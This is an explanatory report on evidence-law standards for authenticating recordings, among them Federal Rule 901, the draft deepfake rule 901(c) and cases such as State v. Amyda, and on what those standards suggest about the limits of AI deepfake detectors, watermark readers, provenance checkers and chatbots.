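# What courts' evidence authentication standards suggest for AI judgments of media authenticity

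## What it means to authenticate a recording, and what AI tools claim to do

In evidence law, authentication is the step in which a party shows that an item it wants to use in court is what the party says it is. The item may be a letter, a bag of white powder, a voicemail or a clip from a doorbell camera. Lawyers call the party offering the item the proponent and the party resisting it the opponent. Much authentication now concerns recordings. More than 80% of American court cases depend to some degree on video, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025).

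Generative AI has made it easy to fabricate convincing recordings, and companies and researchers have responded with software that reports whether a photograph, video or sound file is genuine, altered or AI-generated. In this report, an "AI authenticity tool" is any AI system used this way, including a general chatbot. The question people use these tools to answer is similar to the one a court asks, but usually narrower.

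### Authentic relative to a claim

The American federal test is Rule 901(a), in the United States Code's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011). The proponent must produce enough evidence to support a finding that "the item is what the proponent claims it is". Authenticity in this sense depends on the claim made about a file, such as "this shows the car park on 3 May", so the same file can be authentic for one claim and not for another. The committee that drafted the rule treated authentication as part of relevance and borrowed a phrase from the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who called the need for it "an inherent logical necessity". A video of a different car park, or of the right one in June, does not help a jury decide what happened on 3 May.

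Authenticating a recording involves more than asking whether AI made it, as a case from London shows. After the Unite the Kingdom march on 16 May 2026, posts on Facebook and Instagram showed a large crowd crossing Westminster Bridge, with captions such as "London today". People shared them thousands of times. *Video of 2025 Unite the Kingdom protest shared as last weekend’s march* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, traced the footage to an earlier march in September 2025, when identical clips had been posted. The 2026 route stayed north of the Thames and never crossed the bridge. Because the footage showed a real crowd, a perfect detector of AI-generated video would have correctly found nothing, but the clip was still not an authentic record of 16 May.

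The two findings come apart in the other direction as well. The National Center for State Courts, in *AI-generated evidence*, a guide for American judges, separates "acknowledged" AI-generated evidence from the "unacknowledged" sort. If an engineer offers an AI-made animation of a car crash and describes it as an animation, the item is AI-generated and also exactly what its proponent claims. (Whether the judge should let the jury see it is another matter.)

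A wrong date can also discredit genuine footage, even when nobody claims it is AI-generated. In September 2025 the Metropolitan Police shared a video of the crowd at that month's "Unite the Kingdom" rally, and Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, wrongly attributed it to a 2020 protest against lockdowns. Anyone who believed Grok would have thought the police had passed off old footage as new. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) established the place from landmarks and the date from the police.

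### Genuine, altered and fabricated

Media is genuine if a device recorded it from real events. It is altered if a person or a program then changed it in a way that matters to the claim at issue, and fabricated if someone made it up in whole or in part. Whether a change matters depends on the claim. Compressing a file, brightening it or trimming dead time from the start changes the data, but for most claims the recording remains genuine. If someone trims a video of a fight to remove the ten seconds in which one man throws the first punch, the video is altered for any claim about who started the fight.

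Phone cameras make this line harder to draw because they alter the picture before the photographer sees it. A modern phone merges several exposures into one image and uses neural networks to remove noise and blur. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026), which tested deepfake detectors on smartphone photographs, counted an image as real if a camera captured a physical scene, whatever processing the phone applied, and as fake only if a generative model synthesised the content. By that definition, an ordinary night-mode photograph is real, and a detector that flags it as fake is wrong.

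That seems right for most pictures, but it gives less guidance where the phone's own software supplies some of the content. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Samsung and the University of Toronto, includes the example of a number plate too distant for the lens to resolve. AI zoom turned an R into an A and an M into an N, and made an 8 look like a B. In another example the zoom changed a person's gaze, mouth and teeth, and in a third the low-light mode made a readable QR code unreadable. Masud and colleagues consider most such changes benign, consisting of sharper edges and added texture, but the chance of invented detail grows with the zoom. They propose that the camera save about 180 kilobytes of extra data with each picture, from which a viewer could recover the version before the AI step.

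Defining authenticity relative to a specific claim suits the number plate example better than a general definition does. The photograph is genuine as evidence that a white van stood outside the bank, but altered as evidence of the van's registration. This is true even though nobody tampered with it and the photographer may honestly swear that it came straight from the phone. A tool that returns a one-word result for the whole file cannot report both findings.

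Courts face the same difficulty when lawyers use AI to make the sound or picture of an authentic recording clearer. According to the University of Colorado Boulder account, lawyers are increasingly doing this, and some judges allow it while others do not.

### Four kinds of tool

Masud and colleagues divide image forensics into passive methods, which look for anomalies in the image itself, and active methods, which rely on a signature or watermark that accompanies it. They describe active methods as typically more accurate. However, active methods work only if someone has already attached the signature or watermark.

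**Trained detectors** are passive. Developers fit a statistical model to real and generated images, and the model gives each new file a score. von Stryk and Keuper describe several families. Some detectors search for regular patterns that generators leave in an image when they enlarge a small internal version to full size. Others use a simple classifier trained on image features from CLIP, a general model that was trained to match pictures with captions. Still others measure how closely a generative model can reproduce the image, or test how stable the image's features remain when it is slightly disturbed. The developer chooses a threshold, and the tool reports every file that scores above it as AI-generated.

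A high score from a detector means only that the file resembles the generated images in the developer's collection more than the real ones. Phones now process photographs with networks related to those that generate images, so a real photograph may show some of the same traces. A low score means that the detector did not find the traces it can recognise, and a newer generator may leave different ones. Neither score indicates when or where a camera took the picture.

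**Watermark readers** look for an invisible pattern that an AI company's own software puts into everything it generates. The best known is Google's SynthID. Its public detector covers media made with AI from Google and from partners including OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Google's help page for the checker in its Gemini chatbot, says a detected watermark means Google's AI made or edited all or part of the item. A genuine photograph that someone tidied up with a Google tool can therefore carry the same mark as a picture of an event that never happened. Positive results can also be disputed. Full Fact (2026) found that the SynthID detector flagged five images shared by politicians, who denied using AI.

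A missing watermark proves much less than a detected one. Google tells users that its absence means Google's AI did not make the item, though another company's system might have. The claim about Google's own AI is a little too strong, because Google also concedes that many alterations can make the watermark undetectable, and that very simple images and very small edits may give an unclear result.

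**Checkers of signed provenance records** examine recorded information about a file's origin and later changes. The main technical standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls them Content Credentials. A camera or editing program that supports the standard records statements about the file, such as when and where it originated and what edits followed. It computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the whole record with a secret cryptographic key. A checker later recomputes the hash and tests the signature against the matching public key. If both match, the file and its record have not changed since signing, and the checker can also show who signed.

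C2PA says that this does not establish that the content is true. The record can be incomplete, for instance when someone crops a picture in a program that does not support the standard, and anyone can remove it. C2PA therefore warns against judging a file's trustworthiness merely by whether it has a record. Still, a record made at the moment of filming would have addressed the central question in the London case, because it can include a date. The viewer would then have had to decide only whether to trust the signer and the camera's clock.

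**General chatbots** vary the most of the four. When a user uploads a picture or pastes a link to a post and asks whether it is real, the chatbot may examine the image, search the web, use a watermark reader, or combine these, and it answers in fluent prose in every case. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* says that Gemini checks for the SynthID watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" in the reply. A single paragraph can therefore contain both a watermark result and the chatbot's opinion. When The Intercept (2026) repeatedly asked Gemini about the same doctored photograph from the White House, the answers contradicted each other. In one answer, Gemini called the image authentic without mentioning SynthID, although the reporters had asked for it by name.

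Unlike detectors and watermark readers, chatbots can look for earlier copies of a clip and compare it with news reports, which is how fact-checkers catch a false date. But chatbots do not do this reliably. In a trial by Full Fact (2026), three Gemini models and ChatGPT all dated the September 2025 march video to May 2026.

### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

In an American trial, the judge decides what evidence to admit and the jury decides what to make of it. In a trial without a jury, the judge does both, but they remain separate decisions. Under Rule 104(a) in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), the judge decides preliminary questions, including whether evidence is admissible. When an item matters only if some fact is true, Rule 104(b) requires proof "sufficient to support a finding" of that fact, and the drafting committee treated authentication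 as a question of this kind. The judge therefore normally decides only whether a jury could reasonably find a video authentic, which is a lower bar than finding that it is authentic.

Once the judge admits an item, the jury decides how much weight to give it. Rule 104(e) preserves each party's right to present evidence to the jury about weight and credibility. For example, if a shop manager testifies that a video came from the shop's camera on 3 May and the judge admits it, the opponent can still call a technician to explain that the camera's clock was a month slow, and the jury can disregard the video. The drafters noted that the opponent may always dispute authenticity, even for sealed public documents and other items that need no outside proof of authenticity to be admitted. An authenticated item may also be excluded under another rule, such as the one against hearsay.

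Someone who uploads a clip to an app gets a single answer, with no opponent to contest it and no second decision-maker to weigh it against testimony. Users therefore tend to treat a result of "fake" as a conclusion about what to believe, even when the evidence behind it only justifies asking more questions.

### False alarms and missed fakes

A tool can err by labelling genuine media as fake (a false alarm) or by treating fabricated media as genuine (a missed fake). Both errors occurred in a trial by Full Fact. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models before publishing their own findings. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model treated a fake picture of a broken aeroplane window as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly labelled footage of a 2020 market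 fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and repeated the error after Full Fact had published the correction.

The post that carried the footage of the market fire described the fire wrongly. A user who distrusted the post after consulting Gemini would have been right to do so, but would also have believed that a real fire never happened.

OpenAI and Google both objected to the trial's set-up. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had reached the models through a developer channel and had given them links to posts instead of image files. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its consumer site consistently debunked the same claims on a retest. These are fair reasons not to use the trial to estimate how often today's consumer products make errors, and a count of errors is not a rate. The trial does establish that both errors occur in ordinary use.

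In court, missing a fake or flagging a genuine recording as fake can decide a case. In September 2025, a judge in Alameda County, California, threw out a civil suit after determining that a videotaped witness statement was a deepfake, according to the University of Colorado Boulder account. Had the judge missed it, the defendants would have faced testimony that no witness gave. A false alarm harms people who told the truth, such as an assault victim whose phone video a tool labels AI-generated, or a defendant whose alibi rests on a genuine recording.

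Raising a given detector's threshold for reporting "fake" produces fewer false alarms but more missed fakes, and lowering it does the reverse. It is easy to set the threshold badly without noticing. When von Stryk and Keuper reset detectors' thresholds using newer AI images, several of the detectors flagged real phone photographs far more often. Somebody has to decide which error a tool should avoid more, and how strong the evidence should be before it reports "fake". Courts have had to settle both questions for every kind of evidence.

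## The low threshold for putting a recording before a jury

Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find a recording authentic, so a judge may have to admit a video that he or she doubts. Suppose the shop manager testifies that a video came from the shop's camera on 3 May, and the judge thinks there is only a 40% chance that this is true. The judge should still admit the video if a reasonable juror who heard the same testimony could find it more likely true than not.

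Courts apply a stricter standard to many other questions of admissibility. Those who defend the lenient standard for recordings usually cite what happens later in the trial, and their argument depends partly on a belief about jurors that researchers have begun to test.

### What a judge must find and what a jury could find

Two Supreme Court decisions, a year apart, established the difference between the strict test and the lenient one. In *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), prosecutors wanted a jury to hear a recorded phone call in which the defendant's alleged accomplice discussed a cocaine sale. The hearsay rule excludes most out-of-court statements, but it exempts those that a member of the defendant's conspiracy makes to further it. The jury could therefore hear the call only if there had been a conspiracy and the defendant had belonged to it. The Court held that the judge must decide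 this under Rule 104(a) and must find it more likely than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence.

In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), a man on trial for selling stolen videotapes said he had not known they were stolen. Prosecutors offered evidence that he had also sold television sets from the same supplier, at $28 each. Those sales suggested guilty knowledge only if the televisions were stolen too. The Court applied Rule 104(b), under which the judge had to decide only whether a jury could reasonably find, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the televisions were stolen. The judge did not have to make that finding first. This summary of the holding comes from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules.

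The difference makes sense given what a jury would do with each kind of evidence. The cocaine call would persuade a juror just as much whether or not the law's condition about conspiracy was met, so someone else has to check that condition. But a juror who decides that the televisions were honestly bought will see no point in the sales and ignore them. On this view, authenticity is like the television question, because a juror who thinks a receipt is forged will give it no weight.

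That is plausible for a receipt and less so for a video of an assault. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, said at its May 2026 meeting that a recording of a defendant doing something makes a strong impression and is hard to disregard.

At the same meeting the committee considered Rule 104(a), whose text does not mention the preponderance standard that *Bourjaily* established. The committee believes a similar omission led many courts to treat the requirements for expert testimony as questions for the jury, until a 2023 amendment added the standard to the rule on experts. It voted unanimously to seek public comment on a new sentence in Rule 104(a) that would require the proponent to establish preliminary facts by a preponderance of the evidence unless the rules provide otherwise. Rule 901(a) does provide otherwise, so the proposal would not change the threshold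 for authenticity.

A companion change would remove the idea of "conditional" relevance from Rule 104(b) and apply one reasonable-juror test to all questions of relevance. Ronald Allen, an evidence scholar at Northwestern University, told the committee that relevance always depends on some further fact, which either a witness supplies or the jurors already know. He gave the example of prison guards who put on leather gloves before going to a cell. In a town whose economy depends on the prison, everybody knows the gloves mean a fight, but a jury in Chicago would need a witness to explain it. Jurors also bring such knowledge to recordings. Someone who parks in the car park every day needs little help recognising it in a recording, and most jurors have by now heard of deepfakes.

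### The ordinary routes

Rule 901(b) gives examples of evidence that is enough. The simplest, in Rule 901(b)(1), is testimony from a witness with knowledge. A woman who was in the car park on 3 May watches the clip and testifies that it shows what she saw. Courts call this pictorial testimony, because the video illustrates an eyewitness account. If nobody saw the event, a person who understands the camera system can explain how it records and stores footage, and the jury can then rely on the footage itself. This is the "silent witness" route, often supported by Rule 901(b)(9), which covers processes that produce accurate results.

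Rule 901(b)(4) lets a proponent authenticate an item by its distinctive characteristics, such as its appearance and contents, taken together with the circumstances. The classic example is a letter that mentions things only its supposed author knew. In a video, the distinctive feature may be a scar or a piece of furniture.

*State v. Manning*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided in October 2025, involved a video of a video. A police officer had used his body camera to film a QuikTrip store's monitor as it replayed the surveillance footage. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the store later sent a detective the wrong time stamps, and the detective did not notice in time to get the correct footage, so the prosecution had only the officer's recording. The officer knew too little about the store's system to lay a proper foundation for it, but later testimony made up for the weakness and the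 court reinstated the conviction, according to CaseMine's summary.

Since 2017 a proponent has also been able to replace some live testimony with a written certificate. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, such as a server's log, if a qualified person certifies that the process produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a phone, a disk or a file, if a qualified person certifies that the copy was authenticated by a process of digital identification. That process is usually a comparison of hash values, which are short strings that change if anyone alters the file. The proponent must give the other side notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

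A matching hash under Rule 902(14) shows that the copy in court is the same as the file on the phone, but not how the file got there. Someone who saves a fabricated clip to a phone can therefore get an accurate certificate for the copy. Rule 902(13) has a similar limit. The drafting committee noted that a certificate does not prevent an objection that the information is unreliable. An AI tool that checks hashes or signatures should likewise report only that the file has not changed since a given point.

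Some courts once required much more. *United States v. McMillan*, a 1974 Eighth Circuit decision, set out a technical test for sound recordings that covered the device's capability, the operator's competence, the absence of changes and how the recording had been preserved. Iowa declined to adopt that test in 1978. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2024) refused another defendant's request for it in a case about an altered file, and repeated that "the foundational bar is low".

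### A video with no device and no history

In *State v. Amyda* the prosecution could not have met a test like *McMillan*'s. A woman received a video that showed someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never recovered the device that made it and could not establish the file's digital history. But the woman identified her bedroom, her clothing, her body, and a distinctive tattoo on the hand of the man she named as her abuser. Brown (2026) describes what happened next in the case in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*.

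The defendant, Max Amyda, objected that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. That would be nearly impossible in a case like this one, because the victim was asleep and the person who filmed her had every reason to stay silent. Amyda also invoked the best-evidence rule, which in principle requires the original recording. Iowa, like the federal courts, generally accepts a duplicate unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. Amyda's lawyer argued that AI had created such a question and cited well-known deepfakes.

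The trial judge rejected both arguments, and a jury convicted Amyda of third-degree sexual abuse. On 9 October 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court affirmed. It was unanimous, according to the case summaries in LexBlog's *Nyemaster Goode*. (Justice Edward Mansfield, who wrote the opinion, had attended the federal committee's discussion of deepfakes in May as a liaison member.)

The court held that Iowa's Rule 5.901 allows parties to authenticate a recording with circumstantial evidence, including its distinctive characteristics. The woman's detailed testimony was enough to support a finding that the video showed what the prosecution claimed. On the best-evidence point, the court acknowledged that convincing fabrications are a growing risk, but the defence had offered nothing to suggest that anyone had manipulated this video. Brown reads the decision to mean that the existence of deepfake technology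 does not by itself undermine otherwise sufficient evidence.

The missing history mattered so little because prosecutors needed to show that this man had abused this woman, and she testified about who was in the picture and where it was taken. The wallpaper and the tattoo would have helped far less if the dispute had been about when it was taken.

Maryland's highest court had already taken the same approach in *Mooney v. State* (2024), a shooting case that depended on surveillance footage. It held that a party may authenticate a video with circumstantial evidence, not only through pictorial testimony or the silent-witness method. The test is again whether a reasonable juror could find the video authentic.

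New York's highest court is more suspicious. *Matter of M.S.*, decided four to three on 17 February 2026, concerned recordings from a hacked security camera. A family court had relied on them to find that a mother had failed to protect her daughter from abuse, and a lower appeal court had treated any doubts about them as a matter of weight rather than admissibility. Pryor Cashman's *New York Court of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments* reports that the Court of Appeals held the recordings inadmissible. The majority pointed to the bizarre way the clips had come to light and the long gap between their creation and their recovery. According to a law firm's commentary, *New York’s Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence*, the majority added that deepfakes had made it more suspect to authenticate a recording by matching details of the filmed place to a witness's memory.

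The results may differ because the New York judges had specific reasons to doubt the clips and the Iowa court saw none. But the *Amyda* video also reached the victim from an unknown device, and a New York judge might well have excluded it.

### The argument for letting the jury see it

Put as a series of steps, the case for the low threshold is this:

1. When a judge wrongly excludes a genuine recording, the trial loses that evidence for good.
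2. When a judge wrongly admits a fabricated recording, the opponent can still expose it before the jury reaches a verdict.
3. Jurors who have heard both sides can judge authenticity well enough.
4. So a judge who is in doubt should admit the recording.

The claim about exclusion is mostly right. Without the video in *Amyda*, the prosecution would have had to rely on a victim who had slept through the crime. Jurors cannot correct a wrongful exclusion, because they never learn that the recording exists. Higher courts sometimes can, since federal prosecutors may appeal some pretrial orders that exclude evidence, and the losing side in a civil case may appeal the judgment. But an acquitted defendant stays acquitted, and one imprisoned because a judge excluded a genuine alibi video may wait years for an appeal.

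A party can expose a fake recording at trial, but only if there is evidence of the fakery to find and the party can afford the expensive search for it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has a draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), that would have the judge examine some recordings more closely before admitting them. Daniel Capra, who drafts for the committee as its reporter, confirmed that even under this rule the opponent could still dispute an admitted recording before the jury. One judge told researchers at the Federal Judicial Center about a defendant who fabricated audiovisual evidence that led a grand jury to indict another person. The fabricator eventually pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, but only after the indictment.

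For AI authenticity tools, the courts' reliance on later correction matters more than the exact height of the bar. A tool that passed everything a reasonable person could believe would copy the low bar without the later correction that justifies it. Developers should also be careful about using court rulings as training labels, because a judge who admits a video has found only that a juror could believe it is authentic.

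### How well people can tell

Researchers can test the remaining premise, about jurors' judgment, more directly than the others. *The Authentication Illusion*, a forthcoming law review article by Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier, tests it. The abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). The researchers asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, participants did slightly worse than chance, a statistically significant difference.

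| Medium | Accuracy | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Images | At chance | Took AI-generated items for genuine too readily |
| Audio | At chance | Took AI-generated items for genuine too readily |
| Video | Below chance | Dismissed genuine items as AI-generated too readily |
| Text | Below chance | Dismissed genuine items as AI-generated too readily |

A person's accuracy is separate from their bias toward calling images genuine or fake. In a hypothetical test of 100 images, half of them fake, a person who cannot tell them apart but calls 70 of them genuine would pass 35 of the 50 fakes and reject 15 of the 50 genuine images, for an accuracy of 50%. A court can therefore learn little from an accuracy figure alone about which party the errors will hurt.

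A score below chance is stranger, because guessing alone would not usually produce one. It can happen when people notice real differences but draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues found that people judged white AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real white people. The faces differed in ways that a computer could use to sort them accurately, but participants misinterpreted those features. Something similar may happen with video. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) explains that how easily people can process information affects whether they think it is true. This could count against a grainy but genuine security recording. That is a guess, and Wang and colleagues would need to show which clips misled people and why.

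The other findings are just as awkward for the courts. Legal training gave participants no advantage. Participants were most confident about the medium they judged worst, so jurors can learn little from another juror's confidence about a clip. Participants became less confident after doing the task, but how much less had little to do with how well they did.

Even forensics experts may not be able to spot fakes reliably by eye. Hany Farid, a professor who builds tools for detecting deepfakes, no longer trusts his own eyes and says some fakes now evade those tools, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

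People also did badly in other experiments, though not always worse than chance. *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,276 people on images, audio, video and video with sound, and average accuracy was close to 50%. People who knew more about synthetic media did no better. Participants did somewhat better when a clip had both picture and sound than when it had only one, which offers slight comfort to a court with a full recording. For text, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on news written by humans and by six language models. The participants could not reliably tell the two apart.

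The difference between "at chance" and "below chance" probably matters less than the agreement between the findings. With 1,783 participants, Wang and colleagues could measure precisely how people judged those 28 items. But 28 items across four media is about seven of each, if split evenly, and a few unusually polished fakes or odd-looking genuine videos could push a score below 50%. The result is much stronger evidence that people cannot tell real from fake by looking than that they reliably mistake real videos for fakes and fakes for real ones.

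A moderator who looks at a video flagged by an AI tool and agrees that it seems fake adds almost no check on the tool's mistakes if moderators perform like these participants, and may make others more confident in a false alarm. A useful reviewer would look for an earlier copy, ask for the original file or telephone the person who filmed it. The participants' performance also makes "more accurate than people" a weak recommendation for a detector.

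### What a trial adds to looking

Participants in an online classification task see a clip with no claim attached to it, no witness to vouch for it and no opponent to challenge it. Jurors in *Amyda* watched a video and also heard a woman describe her own bedroom under oath, and the defence could question her about it. They then had to agree on a verdict. The experiments mainly test whether a person can spot a synthetic clip, rather than whether a jury can weigh a witness's account.

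The mix of real and fake items also differs between experiments and courts. People who sign up to sort real media from AI-generated media expect many fakes, and that expectation could make them suspicious of genuine videos. The issue comes up much less often in court. In a Federal Judicial Center survey of federal trial judges, only 15 of the 931 respondents had encountered a deepfake challenge, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. The survey counted challenges, so it doesn't measure how many fakes went unnoticed. Jurors may therefore accept more recordings than the experimental participants did if nobody has warned them about AI, or reject more if a lawyer has discussed deepfakes at length.

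None of these experiments had mock jurors hear testimony about a disputed clip, listen to cross-examination and then deliberate. A good experiment of this kind would give some juries a genuine recording and others a fabricated version of the same event, with the same witness sincerely vouching for both. It would show whether the trial process helps jurors do better than chance or only makes them more confident.

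There is some reason to fear the second outcome, because a convincing fake can mislead the witness as well as the jury. Capra gave the committee the example of a witness who "recognises" the people in a video. Under current law that testimony is enough to send the video to the jury, even if the opponent has made a credible case that it is fake. Wang and colleagues would require proof of authenticity by a preponderance of the evidence once the opponent identifies a specific reason for doubt. But the abstract reports no advantage from legal training, so a judge who only rewatched the clip would be no more reliable than a jury. Wang and colleagues would have judges draw on technical screening, chain of custody and experts.

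The *Amyda* testimony was stronger than bare recognition because it was detailed. A stranger with a video generator would not have known what the woman's bedroom looked like or which tattoo the defendant had on his hand. An acquaintance with photographs of both could have known, and if such a person had made the video, her testimony would have been just as honest and detailed. The match between the recording and her memory was therefore strong evidence against fabrication by an outsider, but only weak evidence against fabrication by someone close to them. At Amyda's trial, nobody offered evidence that such a person existed.

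## Who must prove what when a recording is called a deepfake

Suppose the defence at Amyda's trial had found such a person, perhaps a former flatmate with photographs of the bedroom and the tattoo and an account with an AI video generator. Under the low threshold, the judge would probably still have admitted the video and left the defence to tell the jury about the flatmate. The woman's testimony would have been enough for a reasonable juror to find the video genuine. Some reformers want judges to consider such evidence earlier, but they disagree about how much an opponent should have to produce before the proponent must do more.

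### Two kinds of burden

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring some evidence on a point, and a party that brings none loses on that point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party that bears it loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

At the admission stage, Rule 901(a) places only a burden of production on the party offering the recording, and the shop manager's testimony about the car park video meets it. The opponent has no burden, but an opponent who says only that AI could have made the video has offered no evidence against the manager's testimony.

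### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has a working draft, dated May 2026, that would add a burden of persuasion for some items. A party that challenges an item as fabricated by generative AI, in whole or in part, must first present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". Only then must the proponent demonstrate to the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. (The committee's covering report at one point puts this second burden on the opponent. That is a slip, and the text of the rule is clear.)

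The first step applies Rule 901(a)'s reasonable-juror test to the opponent's evidence, and both parties can pass that test in the same dispute. Suppose the opponent of the car park video produces a repair log showing the camera was out of service on 3 May, and a receipt showing the manager subscribed to a video generator the next day. A reasonable juror could believe either the manager or the documents. Today the judge would leave that dispute to the jury, but under the draft the judge would have to resolve it first.

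| What the opponent offers | The judge's own view of the video | Rule 901(a) today | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim that it is a deepfake | 40% likely to be authentic | Admit | Admit |
| The log and the receipt | 40% likely to be authentic | Admit | Exclude |
| The log and the receipt | Evenly balanced | Admit | Exclude |
| The log and the receipt | 60% likely to be authentic | Admit | Admit |

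The draft would also raise the standard for authentication. According to the committee's explanatory note, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily satisfy the second step, since a deepfake can fool the witness too. The committee gives two reasons for the higher standard: anyone can now make deepfakes cheaply, and jurors find them harder to detect. The draft also covers items that normally need no outside proof of authenticity, such as newspapers, and requires the challenger to give reasonable notice before trial unless the court orders otherwise.

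Capra told the committee about two recent decisions that the draft would have changed. In a New York case, probably *Matter of M.S.*, an appeals court excluded a video, and the dissent complained that the majority was making every proponent prove that a recording is not a deepfake. A federal court in eastern Virginia accepted a witness's testimony as enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge. The draft would have demanded more of the opponent in New York and more of the proponent in Virginia.

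### Fakes made by other means

The draft applies only to generative AI. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee's parent body, asked why it should not cover every alleged forgery. Capra answered that AI fakes are becoming more common and are easier to make and harder to detect. He also warned that a broader rule would unsettle the law in areas such as authenticating social media posts. Judge Furman thought one advantage of a broader rule might be that it wouldn't need to define "generative AI".

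An earlier version of the rule, published by Law360, covered evidence "altered or fabricated" by AI. The May draft mentions only fabrication, "in whole or in part", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers edited recordings. NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025) reports an example from Maura Grossman, a lawyer and research professor at the University of Waterloo, in which someone retouches an exhibit photograph to turn a frown into a smile. The change might be immaterial, or it might settle a dispute about whether a person was frightened. A court would have to decide whether an AI-made smile on a real face is a partial fabrication.

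According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the fabricator who got another person indicted was a confidential informant in Texas, and nobody has established that generative AI produced the material. If the victim had gone to trial able to prove that the recording was false but not knowing how the informant made it, the draft might not have applied. It also could not have prevented the indictment, because the federal evidence rules, except those on privilege, do not bind grand juries.

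The restriction to generative AI looks like the weakest part of the draft. A false recording does the same damage whatever software produced it, and the opponent will often find it easier to show that the event never happened than to show how somebody faked the recording.

### What federal judges would require

In January 2026, the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and the judges of two specialised courts. Of those surveyed, 931 judges, or 45%, replied. Fifteen reported a deepfake challenge, and most of them had seen only one, according to Brinsa.

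Of the judges who had never faced a challenge, 82% said they would require some initial showing before they considered a claim of fabrication. According to an article on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, judges would accept an affidavit, a technical analysis or a corroborating fact. The showing could challenge the recording directly, for instance by pointing to a glitch in the video, or indirectly, with an alibi that contradicts the footage.

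A narrow majority of the judges who had never faced a challenge also wanted the rules amended. The two answers are compatible, because the present rules let judges require an initial showing from the challenger but don't let them raise the standard the proponent must then meet. One committee member asked whether judges could adopt the draft's burden-shifting now, and another pointed out that Rule 901 would still require only enough evidence for a jury to find the item authentic.

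Nearly all of these answers concern a situation the judge has never faced, so they are better evidence of judges' instincts than of their practice. More than half the judges did not reply. The survey also did not cover state courts, which may be its most important gap. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who told Law.com that family cases had become a hotbed for fabricated images.

Authorities outside the federal courts also support expecting a challenger to offer specific evidence. Iowa's Supreme Court relied on the lack of any such evidence in *Amyda*. According to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), the Council has advised judges not to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, or to dismiss such a claim without considering it. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario decision that rejected unsupported claims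 that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

### Rival proposals

**Keeping the present rules.** Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Department of Justice on the committee, argued that courts have dealt with edited photographs for years. She also argued that a special rule might encourage parties to raise deepfake claims, which would delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. Other members pointed out that offering fabricated evidence is already a crime and that parties already call experts when someone disputes a signature. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in 2020 that courts have the tools they need, and still holds that view, according to Starling Lab (2026).

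The present rules let judges reject weak objections. EDRM's *Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake* (2026) describes a case in which a party named Burnley argued that federal law required a complete record of everyone who had accessed a recording, with dates, times and storage locations. The court disagreed because a gap in the chain of custody does not by itself make evidence inadmissible, and it accepted sworn declarations instead. But defenders of the present rules have a weaker answer to the Virginia case, in which the challenge was credible and one witness was still enough.

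**Leaving authenticity to the judge.** Law professor Rebecca Delfino (2025) argues that witness testimony and metadata may not be enough to detect AI manipulation. Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* reports that she had earlier proposed having judges, instead of juries, decide whether evidence is authentic, because studies were beginning to show that jurors cannot detect deepfakes. She says the committee dismissed that idea "out of hand". The draft borrows part of it by having the judge decide first, but the jury can still disagree.

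Legal training gave no advantage in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but Capra favors judges because they will gain experience by handling these disputes repeatedly. At the rate the survey suggests, most will gain it very slowly, and a judge who rules on a video seldom learns whether the ruling was right. Better reasons to involve judges are that they can order a party to produce the original file, hear an expert without a jury present and give written reasons that a higher court can check.

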